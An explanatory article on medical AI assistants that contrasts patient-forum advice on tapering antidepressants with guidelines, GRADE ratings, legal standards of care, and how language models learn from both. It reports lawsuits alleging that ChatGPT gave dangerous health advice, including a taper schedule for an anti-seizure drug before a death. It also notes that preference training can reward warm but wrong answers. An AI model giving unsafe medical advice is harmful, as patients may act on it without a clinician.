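# Medical AI assistants: patient community knowledge and professional standards of care

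## What patient communities and professional standards offer a medical assistant

A medical AI assistant is a program built on a language model (software that writes by predicting likely next words) that people use to ask about symptoms, test results and treatments. It can be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a product sold specifically for health. Its answers draw on knowledge from clinicians, through research, practice and published recommendations, and from patient communities. These communities are groups, usually online, in which people with a condition or their carers exchange information and support. Their members have experiential knowledge, which comes from living with an illness or its treatment rather than from study. Clinicians and patient communities agree about a great deal, but how to stop taking an antidepressant is one of the better-documented disagreements between them.

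### One question, two answers

Suppose someone who has taken an antidepressant for six years asks an assistant how to stop. *Quality statement 4* from NICE, the public body that writes treatment guidance for the health service in England, recommends reducing the dose in stages, which makes withdrawal symptoms (the effects that can follow when a person cuts or stops a drug) less likely and less severe. The committee quoted in NICE's *Adults with depression who want to quit antidepressants should be given support* adds that the clinician and patient should agree on the speed, and that symptoms should have gone or become tolerable before the next cut. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Stopping antidepressants*, stopping takes most people a few weeks or months. Its example, for someone who has not taken the drug for long, is to cut the current dose by about half every two to four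 weeks and to stop from a low dose.

The same person might instead have gone to SurvivingAntidepressants.org, a forum founded in 2011 by a patient writing under a pseudonym. Altostrata reports in *The Future of Withdrawal Studies Is Already Written* that the forum had 23,740 registered members by the time it became read-only in January 2026. Patients often recommend tapering much more slowly than in the College's example. One lay reader, commenting on *New guide to stopping antidepressants* on RxISK, a website about drug side effects, suggests cutting perhaps 5% of the previous dose each month, warns against switching drugs, and knows of people in their fifth year of tapering.

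Both schedules remove a fixed fraction of the remaining dose at each step. Halving the dose every two to four weeks brings it to a sixteenth of the starting dose after four steps, or eight to sixteen weeks. Cutting it by 5% a month leaves $0.95^n$ of the starting dose after $n$ months, so it takes about 54 months, or four and a half years, to reach a sixteenth.

This makes the gap look wider than it is, because the College's example is for short use and our asker has six years of use. Professional advice also varies a lot. The American Psychiatric Association's guidance, which Horowitz (2022) quotes in a lecture on withdrawal, is to taper "over the course of at least several weeks". *How to stop antidepressants* (2025), from the University of British Columbia's Therapeutics Initiative, suggests that high-risk patients consider tapering over months or even years, with a check every two to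 four weeks after each cut and the option to pause or return to a higher dose. Everyone quoted here accepts gradual tapering, but they disagree about how slow the default should be and who needs to go slower. *How Slow is “Slow” When It Comes to Tapering Off Psychiatric Medications?*, from Inner Compass Initiative's site for people coming off these drugs, attributes the lack of an answer to a general lack of research.

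NICE's statement rests on a clinical guideline, which is a professional or public body's published recommendations on how to treat a condition. Guidelines vary in how firmly they recommend things, and an informed patient could reasonably decline some of their recommendations. The standard of care is what one would expect a competent clinician to do in the circumstances, and it is also the legal test for negligence. It concerns this patient, including the six years, whereas a guideline addresses patients in general.

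### Four things a patient community can supply

People who want assistants "aligned to patients" could mean at least four things, because a patient community produces four kinds of material. The comment on RxISK's page mixes two of them in a few lines.

"Switching rarely works" is a medical claim, a statement about what causes, detects or treats illness, which evidence can show to be true or false. An assistant aligned to patients on medical claims would assert what the community believes, and the only good reason to do that is that the belief is true. Popularity is weak evidence, since a thousand members who repeat a tapering rule may all have read it in the same thread. The professional version is not automatically safer, so each claim has to be checked individually, whoever makes it. National Elf Service's *Expertise from outside the Academy* reports that most guidelines described symptoms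 on stopping a drug as "mild and brief" and recommended two to four weeks. Its psychiatry-trained writer had a different experience when coming off the drug, and found the most useful advice on peer support sites.

An experience report is a patient's statement of what happened to them. *When Tapering Antidepressants, is Going Slow Always the Best Strategy?*, published by Mad in America, a site critical of mainstream psychiatry, describes a taper that took two and a half years and sped up at the lower doses, against the usual advice. The writer says there is no way to know whether that was right, because nobody can go through the same withdrawal twice. Even an entirely accurate report therefore cannot show which schedule works better. An aligned assistant would faithfully describe what patients go through, including how much it varies, and would not use one person's course to predict another's.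 Sampling is also a problem, because people who stop without trouble have little reason to join a withdrawal forum, so even a perfect summary of its posts would describe the harder cases.

Patient preferences are what a patient wants from treatment and which burdens or risks they accept. One person will measure out tiny doses of liquid for four years to avoid a bad withdrawal, while another would rather have three awful weeks and be done with it. No trial can prove either of them wrong. Patients have their strongest claim to decide here, but only for their own case. A forum's average preference is just a guess about what a particular user wants, so an assistant aligned to preferences would mostly ask. Communities can add burdens that a clinician might not think of. The same Mad in America writer describes people on very long tapers who constantly wonder whether they have got the speed wrong,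 a burden that a table of doses would not include.

Patient communities also have support norms, which are expectations about how members should speak to and help each other. The volunteers who ran SurvivingAntidepressants.org offered peer support, made clear that they did not diagnose or prescribe, and encouraged members to help others in turn. An assistant could adopt much of this manner, such as taking a person's account seriously, without adopting any of the forum's beliefs about drugs. But where members expect to be believed, correcting a false claim can feel like a breach of the norm, and an assistant that has learned the community's manner may also be reluctant to correct people.

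### How a language model learns from people

Human knowledge enters an assistant by four main routes, none of which sorts posts into claims, experiences, preferences and norms unless someone designs it to.

Medical assistants absorb patient knowledge and professional standards mainly through their training text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of medicine. But this procedure rewards true text only so far as it is also likely. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical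 questions* that the web text probably includes laypeople's health advice and outdated guidelines alongside the scientific literature, and that models can favour whatever is most common. They argue this on general grounds and did not inspect any company's data, but advice on stopping antidepressants fits their description. Mad in America's *Withdrawal Protocols* still describes professional guidelines as commonly recommending two to four weeks, and contrasts this with feedback from patient communities. NICE now leaves the speed to clinician and patient. A model trained on all of this learns from the old advice, the complaints about it and the new advice, with nothing that reliably marks which is current.

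Next, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant instead of merely continuing documents. The model learns to imitate whoever wrote those answers. If developers use forum replies instead of answers written by clinicians, the model copies forum members' claims about dosing along with their tone.

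Preference training works from judgements about answers. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any new answer a score $r$ as the raters would. In the usual set-up the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{raters choose A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

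If the two answers have equal scores, raters should choose A about half the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, they should choose it about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Some methods adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

What an assistant learns from preferred answers depends on who chose them and why. To test chatbots, Draelos and colleagues had physicians accept an answer only if it matched what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. Developers could train on judgements like those. They could also use community approval, the votes, replies and survival after moderation that show what a community accepts, and treat the higher-voted of two forum replies as the better one. But votes do not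 record why members cast them. Members might upvote the 5%-a-month comment because they think the rule is correct, because the same thing happened to them, because they too would rather go slowly, or because the writer was kind to a frightened newcomer. A reward model fitted to those votes combines all these reasons into a single score, so a warm answer with a bad dosing rule can outscore a curt one that is right. Graders can score these qualities separately with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for an answer, but somebody has to choose the criteria and the weights.

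The last route, retrieval, does not change the model's weights. The assistant runs a search when the question arrives, and the software adds the pages it finds to the model's input. This can bring in guidance newer than the training text, and it lets the assistant cite sources for its statements. OpenAI described its GPT-5 models, since superseded, as more likely to browse for the latest research, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). But browsing does not guarantee that the assistant will find research. A search on stopping antidepressants can return NICE guidance, a university bulletin or an old forum thread, even if the forum is now read-only, as long as its pages are still online.

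### How many people ask

About a third of American adults now put health questions to AI. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults that the polling organisation Pew ran in June, reports that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% use them to get information about treatments. The two-point difference between the polls does not show growth, because KFF asked about the past year and Pew asked about any use. In the same Pew survey, 51% of adults used chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026), so roughly two in three chatbot users ask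 them about health. A later KFF (2026) poll, which is better evidence of a trend, found that 29% use AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

In an October 2025 survey for Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 85% of U.S. adults said they at least sometimes got health information from providers, 66% from people with a similar health issue, and 22% from chatbots. Americans also don't seem eager to give up their doctors. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% expect AI to make relations between patients and doctors worse, while 10% expect it to improve them.

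But a chatbot's answer is sometimes the last advice a person gets before acting. KFF's March poll found that 58% of those who had asked AI about physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, while only 42% of those who had asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional. People can also stop taking a drug at home on their own. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its AI had given dangerous and inaccurate advice. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates the harm that a wrong answer about tapering could do.

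A person who reads a patient forum and then sees a doctor knows which of them said what. An assistant that has learned from both may combine them in one fluent paragraph without showing where each part came from. Learning from patient communities could make its answers more relevant to what patients face, spread false medical claims, or do both, since the same thread can describe withdrawal better than a leaflet does and get the pharmacology wrong. An experiment that measures only whether patients like the answers, or only whether physicians find errors in them, can therefore miss one of these effects.

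## How professional standards are made and how certain they are

A NICE committee developed the advice to reduce an antidepressant in stages by taking a specific question, reviewing the studies on it and debating what to recommend. Many guideline bodies organise this work with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a set of rules for rating evidence and turning it into recommendations. According to *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines*, an editorial in a gastroenterology journal, more than 100 organisations have adopted GRADE, including the World Health Organization.

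### From a question to a recommendation

*GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) follows one panel through the process. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, often take warfarin. It prevents clots but can cause bleeding and requires frequent blood tests. Dabigatran is a newer drug taken at a fixed dose. The panel asked whether patients at moderate to high risk of stroke who already take warfarin should switch to dabigatran.

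Before looking at evidence, panel members write down which patients the recommendation will cover, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. Here the outcomes were death, stroke, major bleeding, heart attack and the burden of treatment. A harm that nobody lists at this stage is unlikely to influence the recommendation. For example, a committee on antidepressants that listed relapse but not withdrawal symptoms could review every trial correctly and still miss a harm that patients complain about on forums.

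A technical team then looks for studies, preferably through a systematic review, which is a search with a stated method and stated criteria for what to include. In this case the review found a single large trial, RE-LY. Its researchers randomly allocated 18,113 patients to warfarin or to one of two doses of dabigatran and followed them for a median of two years. These are the results for the higher dose:

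| Outcome | With warfarin, per 1,000 patients | Difference with dabigatran (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 81 | 8 fewer (17 fewer to 1 more) | Moderate |
| Stroke or other clot blocking an artery | 34 | 11 fewer (6 to 15 fewer) | Moderate |
| Major bleeding | 70 | 4 fewer (12 fewer to 6 more) | Moderate |
| Heart attack | 12 | 4 more (0 to 9 more) | Low |

The last column is GRADE's rating of how much to trust each number. Results from randomised trials start at high certainty, and results from other studies start at low. Raters lower the rating if the studies are open to bias, have inconsistent results, fit the question poorly, are too small, or probably have unpublished counterparts with less favourable results. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children,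 explains that they can raise it for non-randomised studies, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. According to *The European Multidisciplinary Evidence‐Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer*, the true effect lies close to the estimate when certainty is high, might be substantially different when certainty is low, and is probably substantially different when certainty is very low.

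The panel rated RE-LY's results down one level because the trial did not hide who was taking warfarin, which could have made dabigatran look better. It rated the heart attack result down another level because there were only 172 heart attacks. Under GRADE, the overall rating is supposed to be the lowest rating for any outcome critical to the decision. The panel lists heart attack as critical in its table and rates that evidence low, but its overall rating is moderate. The ratings still involve judgement, though readers can see where it was used.

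The panel then weighs the considerations for and against a treatment using an evidence-to-decision framework, a form with 12 criteria for recommendations that cover a whole population. The criteria cover the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, how much patients value each outcome, cost, fairness, and whether people would accept the treatment and could get it. Research on patients' values suggested that a typical patient cares about three times as much about avoiding a stroke as about avoiding a major gastrointestinal bleed. If we leave deaths aside and treat every major bleed as gastrointestinal, the 11 strokes and 4 major bleeds that dabigatran avoided per 1,000 patients in the trial are worth $3 \times 11 + 4 = 37$ avoided bleeds. The four extra heart attacks would cancel this advantage only for someone who minded a heart attack more than nine times as much as a bleed. GRADE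 doesn't require this calculation, but it shows how a panel can combine trial results with patients' values.

That sum favours switching for the average patient, but people whose blood tests stay in range on warfarin would do about equally well on either drug, apart from the burden of the tests. Dabigatran would also cost an estimated €30 million more a year for 66,000 patients, and the panel worried about rare severe side effects. It therefore made conditional recommendations to switch only patients whose warfarin is poorly controlled even though they take it properly, and to keep the others on warfarin.

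The panel was advising a national health system. Alonso-Coello and colleagues point out that a panel advising individual patients with good insurance might recommend the newer drugs, because they are less of a burden. An assistant that repeats the health system's recommendation to such a patient is passing on a judgement based partly on the system's budget.

Patients also sit on panels. NICE's committees have at least two lay members, typically people who have used the service in question or cared for someone who did. They can point out outcomes that the researchers forgot, judge whether a burden is bearable and object to wording that patients would misread. Their experience does not change the certainty rating of a trial. Two people can't represent the full range of patients' preferences, so panels also look for research on what patients value.

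### What strong and conditional recommendations leave open

Panels make a strong recommendation when they expect that all or almost all informed people would follow it, and a conditional one when they expect that most would but a substantial number would not. These definitions come from *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, which tells clinicians to spend time on shared decision-making when a recommendation is conditional.

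Uncertain evidence is one reason for a conditional recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules, under which low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation in all but special circumstances. The other reason is that the benefits and harms are closely balanced or that patients weigh them differently, and more trials would not settle that. For example, some people on well-controlled warfarin would gladly switch drugs just to stop having the blood tests. A patient who does so isn't defying the guideline, because the panel expected some patients to choose differently.

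A strong recommendation leaves much less room for preference, though still some. In *Strength of the recommendation*, the Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of guideline developers, argues that panels only assume that nearly everyone would agree, and that their own preferences may not match those of patients. Different panels also sometimes grade the same question differently, according to GIN. It cites a German guideline on coronary artery disease, whose panel wrote a decision aid for statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) even though most guidelines strongly recommend them for this disease. For strong recommendations against a treatment, GIN suggests explaining the reasons instead of presenting options, since few people would want something that harms them and does no good.

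An assistant can lose these distinctions when it paraphrases a guideline. *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, which covers stopping a class of sedatives, uses "clinicians should" for a strong recommendation and "clinicians can consider" for a conditional one. An assistant that writes "guidelines recommend" for both makes an option sound like a rule, even if every fact about the drug is correct. The older term for "conditional" is "weak", and GIN cites research in which members of the public often took "weak" to mean that the treatment doesn't work.

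### How much rests on trials, and for how long

Many recommendations rest on weaker evidence than their confident wording suggests. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) reviewed 51 heart disease guidelines in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*. Only 8.5% of the 2,930 American recommendations and 14.2% of the 3,399 European ones had the societies' top evidence grade, which requires several randomised trials or a single large one. Expert opinion alone supported 41.5% of the American recommendations and 54.8% of the European ones.

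The share of American recommendations with any trial behind them is higher than 8.5%, because the middle grade includes recommendations that rest on one smaller trial as well as those that rest on observational studies. American guidelines began to separate the two in 2015, and 26.5% of the middle-grade recommendations since then had randomised data. If that proportion held for all middle-grade recommendations, about 22% of the American recommendations would have some randomised evidence, which is still a small share.

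More recent guidelines look similar. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, examined 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and found that 14.1% of recommendations had the top grade and 46% rested on expert opinion. Two of the 47 European guidelines declared a systematic search for evidence, compared with 27 of the 29 American ones.

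A missing trial isn't always a problem, since some advice is too obvious to need one and some trials would be unethical. It is more worrying when panels make strong recommendations on poor evidence. The tables in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* show that 504 recommendations in 12 American cardiology guidelines rested on low-quality evidence, and 232 of them (46%) were strong. An assistant that takes "strong" to mean "well proven" will be wrong quite often. McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007) noted in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* that different panels often disagree about how to treat the same condition, even when they cite the same trials.

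Later trials sometimes show that an accepted practice doesn't work. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counted an established practice as reversed if it turned out to be no better than what came before or than doing less. It found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed. Of the 1,644 that tested established ones, 24% were reversals. One concerned mirtazapine, an antidepressant that guidelines recommended as a first choice for depression at any age. It worked no better than a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease.

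Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and the three journals may favour surprising results, so the finding doesn't mean that a quarter of medicine is wrong. Later systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals, and most of the rest had inconclusive reviews or none. The list also includes dietary supplements and wearable fitness trackers, which people can buy without seeing a doctor, so patients' own habits are open to reversal too.

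Guidelines also go out of date. About 86% of NICE's were still current three years after publication, and their median lifespan was five years. That short lifespan helps explain how outdated guidance ends up in an assistant's training text. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes how NICE responded to the pandemic with "living" guidelines, whose recommendations its staff monitor continuously and update when something changes.

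Low certainty means that the true effect may be quite different from the estimate, but it doesn't indicate in which direction, so these figures don't support a patient community's own view. Suppose a panel thinks it 60% likely that a four-week taper is safe for most people. The remaining 40% is split among all the alternatives, including six weeks, six months, four years and the possibility that the right speed depends mostly on the person. A forum's rule of cutting 5% a month needs evidence of its own, and under GRADE a collection of members' reports would start at low certainty at best. Low certainty does justify stating the guideline more tentatively and being more willing to revise it, as panels have sometimes done after patients objected.

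### What doctors tell each other

Guidelines are only part of what clinicians know. For *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* (2018), Wieringa, a GP, and three co-authors read more than 1,400 posts about cholesterol and statins from 2013 to 2015 on doctors' online networks in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway. In the British network, a Facebook group of GPs, 46 of 76 threads contained none of the words "NICE", "evidence", "study", "guidance" or "guideline". Members were more likely to describe a patient and ask what others would do. One member, discussing a borderline case, wrote of a gut feeling that they would want a statin themselves.

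Wieringa and colleagues relate this to "mindlines", a term from earlier research for the largely unspoken knowledge that clinicians build up from training, colleagues and cases. The doctors' threads had some of the same biases as patient forums. People rarely post about ordinary cases, so 16 of the 44 British threads that began with a patient involved an inherited form of high cholesterol that affects 0.2% of the population.

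These doctors may have known the relevant guideline and posted only because it did not settle their case, so their posts do not show that they ignored guidelines. About 150 people wrote all the British posts, which covered one topic. Dutch GPs, who have a single national guideline with little competition, referred to guidelines in 18 of 56 posts. Still, clinicians' recommendations and guideline recommendations are clearly different sources, and developers who pay physicians to rate answers or write rubrics get some mixture of the two.

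### The legal standard of care

Courts, not guideline panels, decide what the law requires of a clinician. The English test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when his doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors would act differently. In *Bolitho* (1997) the House of Lords added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. A doctor who departs from a guideline is therefore not automatically negligent. A doctor who recommends a four-year taper could defend it by finding responsible psychiatrists who do the same, but not by citing thousands of forum members.

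The rule for what doctors must tell patients is different. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. Posts in patient communities can help doctors learn which risks people in that position care about. The profession still decides which alternatives are reasonable, as the same court confirmed in *McCulloch* (2023). Some American states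 use a patient-based test for disclosure, while others use a test based on what a reasonable physician would disclose.

These standards are hard to apply to software. Nobody can sue a program, so any duty falls on the people and companies behind it. A doctor who relies on an assistant still owes the patient the usual care. When a person asks a chatbot directly, there is no doctor, and it is still unclear whether the developer owes that person a duty and whether a court should judge the answer by the standard of a careful software company or of a competent clinician.

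Product liability is another route, because it can make a producer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. The European Union's 2024 directive counts software as a product. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's answer is both the output of a product and published advice.

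### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

American courts may soon have to settle some of these questions. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* (Bonk, 2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT's recommendations were "extremely dangerous". The suit also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

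The October suit over the death of the Seattle woman with epilepsy bears most directly on tapering. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to come off her anti-seizure drug, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Tanatarova, writing on December 1, reported no ruling in either the Florida or the Seattle case.

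The licensing claim could matter for the standard of care. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not in itself prove negligence, but that anyone who offers treatment must meet the standard of those who offer it lawfully. If courts elsewhere extended that reasoning to chatbots, which is far from certain, developers would be held to the clinician's standard. They could then defend a tapering schedule that responsible doctors use, but not one that only a forum recommends, even if the forum's schedule worked better. Legislators may settle the matter before the courts do. Tanatarova describes a draft Utah bill that would establish whether AI developers, doctors or healthcare organisations are liable when an AI error harms a patient.

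## What patients learn from living with an illness and from each other

People with diabetes make decisions about food, exercise and insulin every day, nearly all of them without a doctor present. In 1976 the sociologist Thomasina Borkman, who studied self-help groups, introduced the term "experiential knowledge" for what people learn in this way. She described it as practical information together with the person's conviction that the information is right. People can become convinced of more than their experience shows. Someone who started reducing their medication dose more gradually and then felt better knows that both things happened, and may feel just as sure that the first caused the second.

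Borkman contrasted what patients learn from experience with professional knowledge, which researchers build up systematically and organise by theory. Patients judge what they know by whether it helps with an immediate problem. Borkman also thought groups were essential, because people who pool their experiences can see which parts of a problem they share and which are unique to one member.

### The case for taking patients' knowledge seriously

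AIDS activists in the United States showed that patients could know things that researchers needed to know. In the 1980s, many activists objected to the design of drug trials, which often barred participants from taking other medicines. They knew that desperate participants broke these rules, and that some had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting a placebo. Researchers needed to know this because a trial gives a misleading comparison if its participants secretly take other drugs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how the activists made researchers listen. They learned the language of virology and statistics, spoke for the patients whom the trials had to recruit, and sided with scientists who already wanted trials to resemble ordinary care. The activists changed how researchers ran trials, and some joined the committees that planned the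 trials.

These activists were close to the disease but had also studied hard, so their success doesn't show that experience alone would have been enough. Epstein also describes a growing divide between activists who had mastered the science and those who had not.

A second argument concerns fairness. *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014), by the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, applies Miranda Fricker's idea that one can wrong people specifically as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of a prejudice, such as the assumption that ill people are emotionally unstable or can't think clearly. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to make an experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it. Carel and Kidd's blog post *Epistemic injustice and illness* (2014) suggests that health professionals often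 dismiss what patients tell them as irrelevant, confused, too emotional or a waste of time.

A reply, *Testimonial injustice in healthcare*, argues that in some cases the professional has merely failed to acknowledge what the patient said, rather than dismissed it out of prejudice, and that the remedy is better communication. Patients feel unheard either way, so their complaints alone can't show how common prejudice is.

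The fairness argument also supports less than people sometimes assume. If the wrong is giving someone's word too little weight, the remedy is to give it the right weight, which depends on what they are saying. A doctor who disbelieves a patient's pain because the patient sounds anxious makes the mistake that Carel and Kidd describe, but it may not be a mistake to accept the pain and doubt the patient's theory of its cause.

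### Whether experience amounts to expertise

In 2003 the sociologist Lindsay Prior argued against colleagues who had begun to write about "lay experts". Prior said that patients know their own bodies and circumstances intimately, but that living with a disease rarely teaches them the technical details of its causes or management. A patient's experience also covers only one case, which may be unusual.

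Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, also reject the phrase "lay expertise", because a layperson is by definition not an expert. They conclude that some people without qualifications are simply experts. This kind of expertise requires experience, but experience doesn't guarantee it. For example, most people have a lot of experience of lying in bed in the morning but have not gained any special skill from it.

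Collins and Evans then distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field, while those with interactional expertise know enough to discuss it with contributors, as a sociologist might with the physicists they study. Their main example comes from Cumbria in northern England, where fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the hills. Local sheep farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on that land, which was relevant to limiting the damage, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. The farmers could have contributed without learning radiation science if the scientists had learned to understand them. Collins and Evans hold that whichever side can understand the other must take responsibility for combining what both know, as the AIDS activists had to do.

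This answers Prior better than a general defence of patients would, because it lets us judge each member of a forum separately. Someone who has helped hundreds of people through a taper may well know things about tapering that many psychiatrists don't. A newcomer three weeks into a bad withdrawal can report an experience but may have no expertise. Neither has learned from these experiences how the drug acts on the brain. The same reasoning applies to professionals. Collins and Evans count scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary members of the public, so a cardiologist has no special authority on antidepressant withdrawal.

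They also distinguish expertise from having a stake in a decision, so a patient who knows no pharmacology still has the right to refuse a drug.

### How a community builds shared knowledge

Patients' reports become more useful when other patients compare and question them. In *Dialogic sharing of lived experience in different self-help/mutual aid groups*, Borkman and Munn-Giddings (2017) re-examined data from carers' groups and Alcoholics Anonymous. They describe members' sharing as a form of dialogue that helps a group investigate a problem and build knowledge about it.

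Members of online patient groups must first decide whom to believe. *You get to know the people and whether they're talking sense* (Brady, Segar and Sanders, 2016) is based on interviews with 21 people with diabetes and 20 with ME/CFS, an illness that causes long-lasting exhaustion and whose nature and treatment are disputed. Interviewees trusted members who resembled them. One woman with type 1 diabetes who played a lot of sport took advice about insulin from an athlete, and reasoned that what suited a very small person on a low dose probably wouldn't suit her. Interviewees also gave weight to a formal diagnosis, years of living with the condition, advice that had worked before, and clear writing. Trusting clear writing favours educated members whether or not they are right.

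Some of these tests are sensible. An athlete's experience with insulin is more relevant to another athlete. But people also favoured members who shared their views, which can make a group more confident without making it more accurate.

One man with diabetes said he might try an idea if four or five people suggested something similar. How much that agreement is worth depends on whether they reached it separately. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each member has a 60% chance of being right. If five members independently choose the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

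$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 88\%$$

If four of the five replies repeat what the fifth said, the figure is still 60%. A reader who sees five matching replies often cannot tell whether they were written independently.

How easily patients can judge advice also depends on their condition. People with diabetes can try a suggestion and check their blood sugar. Brady and colleagues point out that people with ME/CFS have no comparable measurement, so they find it harder to learn whose advice is sound. Many interviewees trusted their own ability to spot misinformation but worried about other people's. At least 71% of the interviewees had a degree or equivalent, compared with 27% of the population of England and Wales, so they may have been better at spotting misinformation than most forum users.

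Patient communities correct mistakes, but correction competes with other aims. In *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, Feng He (2026) studied 337 threads that mentioned AI on House086, China's largest forum for people with lymphoma (a blood cancer) and their carers. In one, a carer asked whether a chatbot was right that public insurance now covered an expensive drug. One member couldn't find the news, and another confirmed that patients still paid the full price. In another, a doctor had advised against a treatment that a chatbot recommended. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms, only one of which was risky for people with weakened immune systems. The patient later found doctors who acted in line with this advice.

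In a third thread, a chatbot's reading of a very low laboratory value frightened a patient, and a member reassured the patient that the AI had probably misread the report. Feng He checked the uploaded image and found no such error. The value was abnormal enough to warrant concern. The forum's support norms encourage this kind of reassurance, but the member was wrong to blame the AI.

Members responded at least partly to what the person had asked for in 82% of the threads, but said nothing about the AI in 73%. Even when someone explicitly asked them to judge between sources, usually including an AI answer, they ignored the AI in 71% of cases. These figures only measure how members treat AI answers, and members may correct each other's claims more often. The figures also depend on the judgement of one researcher, who used a language model to code the threads. Some apparent agreement on the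 forum wasn't genuine. A single account that looked promotional produced over 80% of the mentions of two AI tools, and the researcher removed its posts from the main analysis.

Feng He cites earlier research that found members of TuDiabetes, a diabetes forum, often valued a range of perspectives more than a single answer. A range of perspectives helps with questions about living with a disease, where different answers may be right for different people, but it is less useful for a question about a maximum safe dose.

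### What moderators and missing members do to the record

Moderators decide which posts stay up, so they shape what a community appears to know. For *Online peer support in rheumatology*, Ahmed, Piper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,316 patients with conditions such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, and 317 clinicians. About 85% of the patients had found helpful information in online groups, and 48% said members sometimes passed on incorrect information. Patients and clinicians both thought good moderation made a large difference. Some clinicians wanted a professional to take part, but much of what patients valued came from speaking openly, which a doctor's presence might discourage.

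Although 48% of patients had noticed misinformation, that figure doesn't show how much of the advice was wrong, which researchers have measured separately. The 85% figure is probably biased in the groups' favor, because most respondents found the survey through them. Of the clinicians surveyed, 71% considered online groups helpful and only 8% considered them unhelpful.

Much of the help patients gave each other was too ordinary for a clinic appointment, such as how to open a jar with arthritic hands. But groups pool only the experience of people who feel able to take part. A man with lupus reported that his posts met hostility or silence. Another patient noticed that the pictures people shared didn't show dark skin. If such members leave or stay quiet, the group comes to describe lupus as it affects white women, and a newcomer or a language model couldn't tell from the remaining posts that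 other patients' experience is missing.

### What people write about statins

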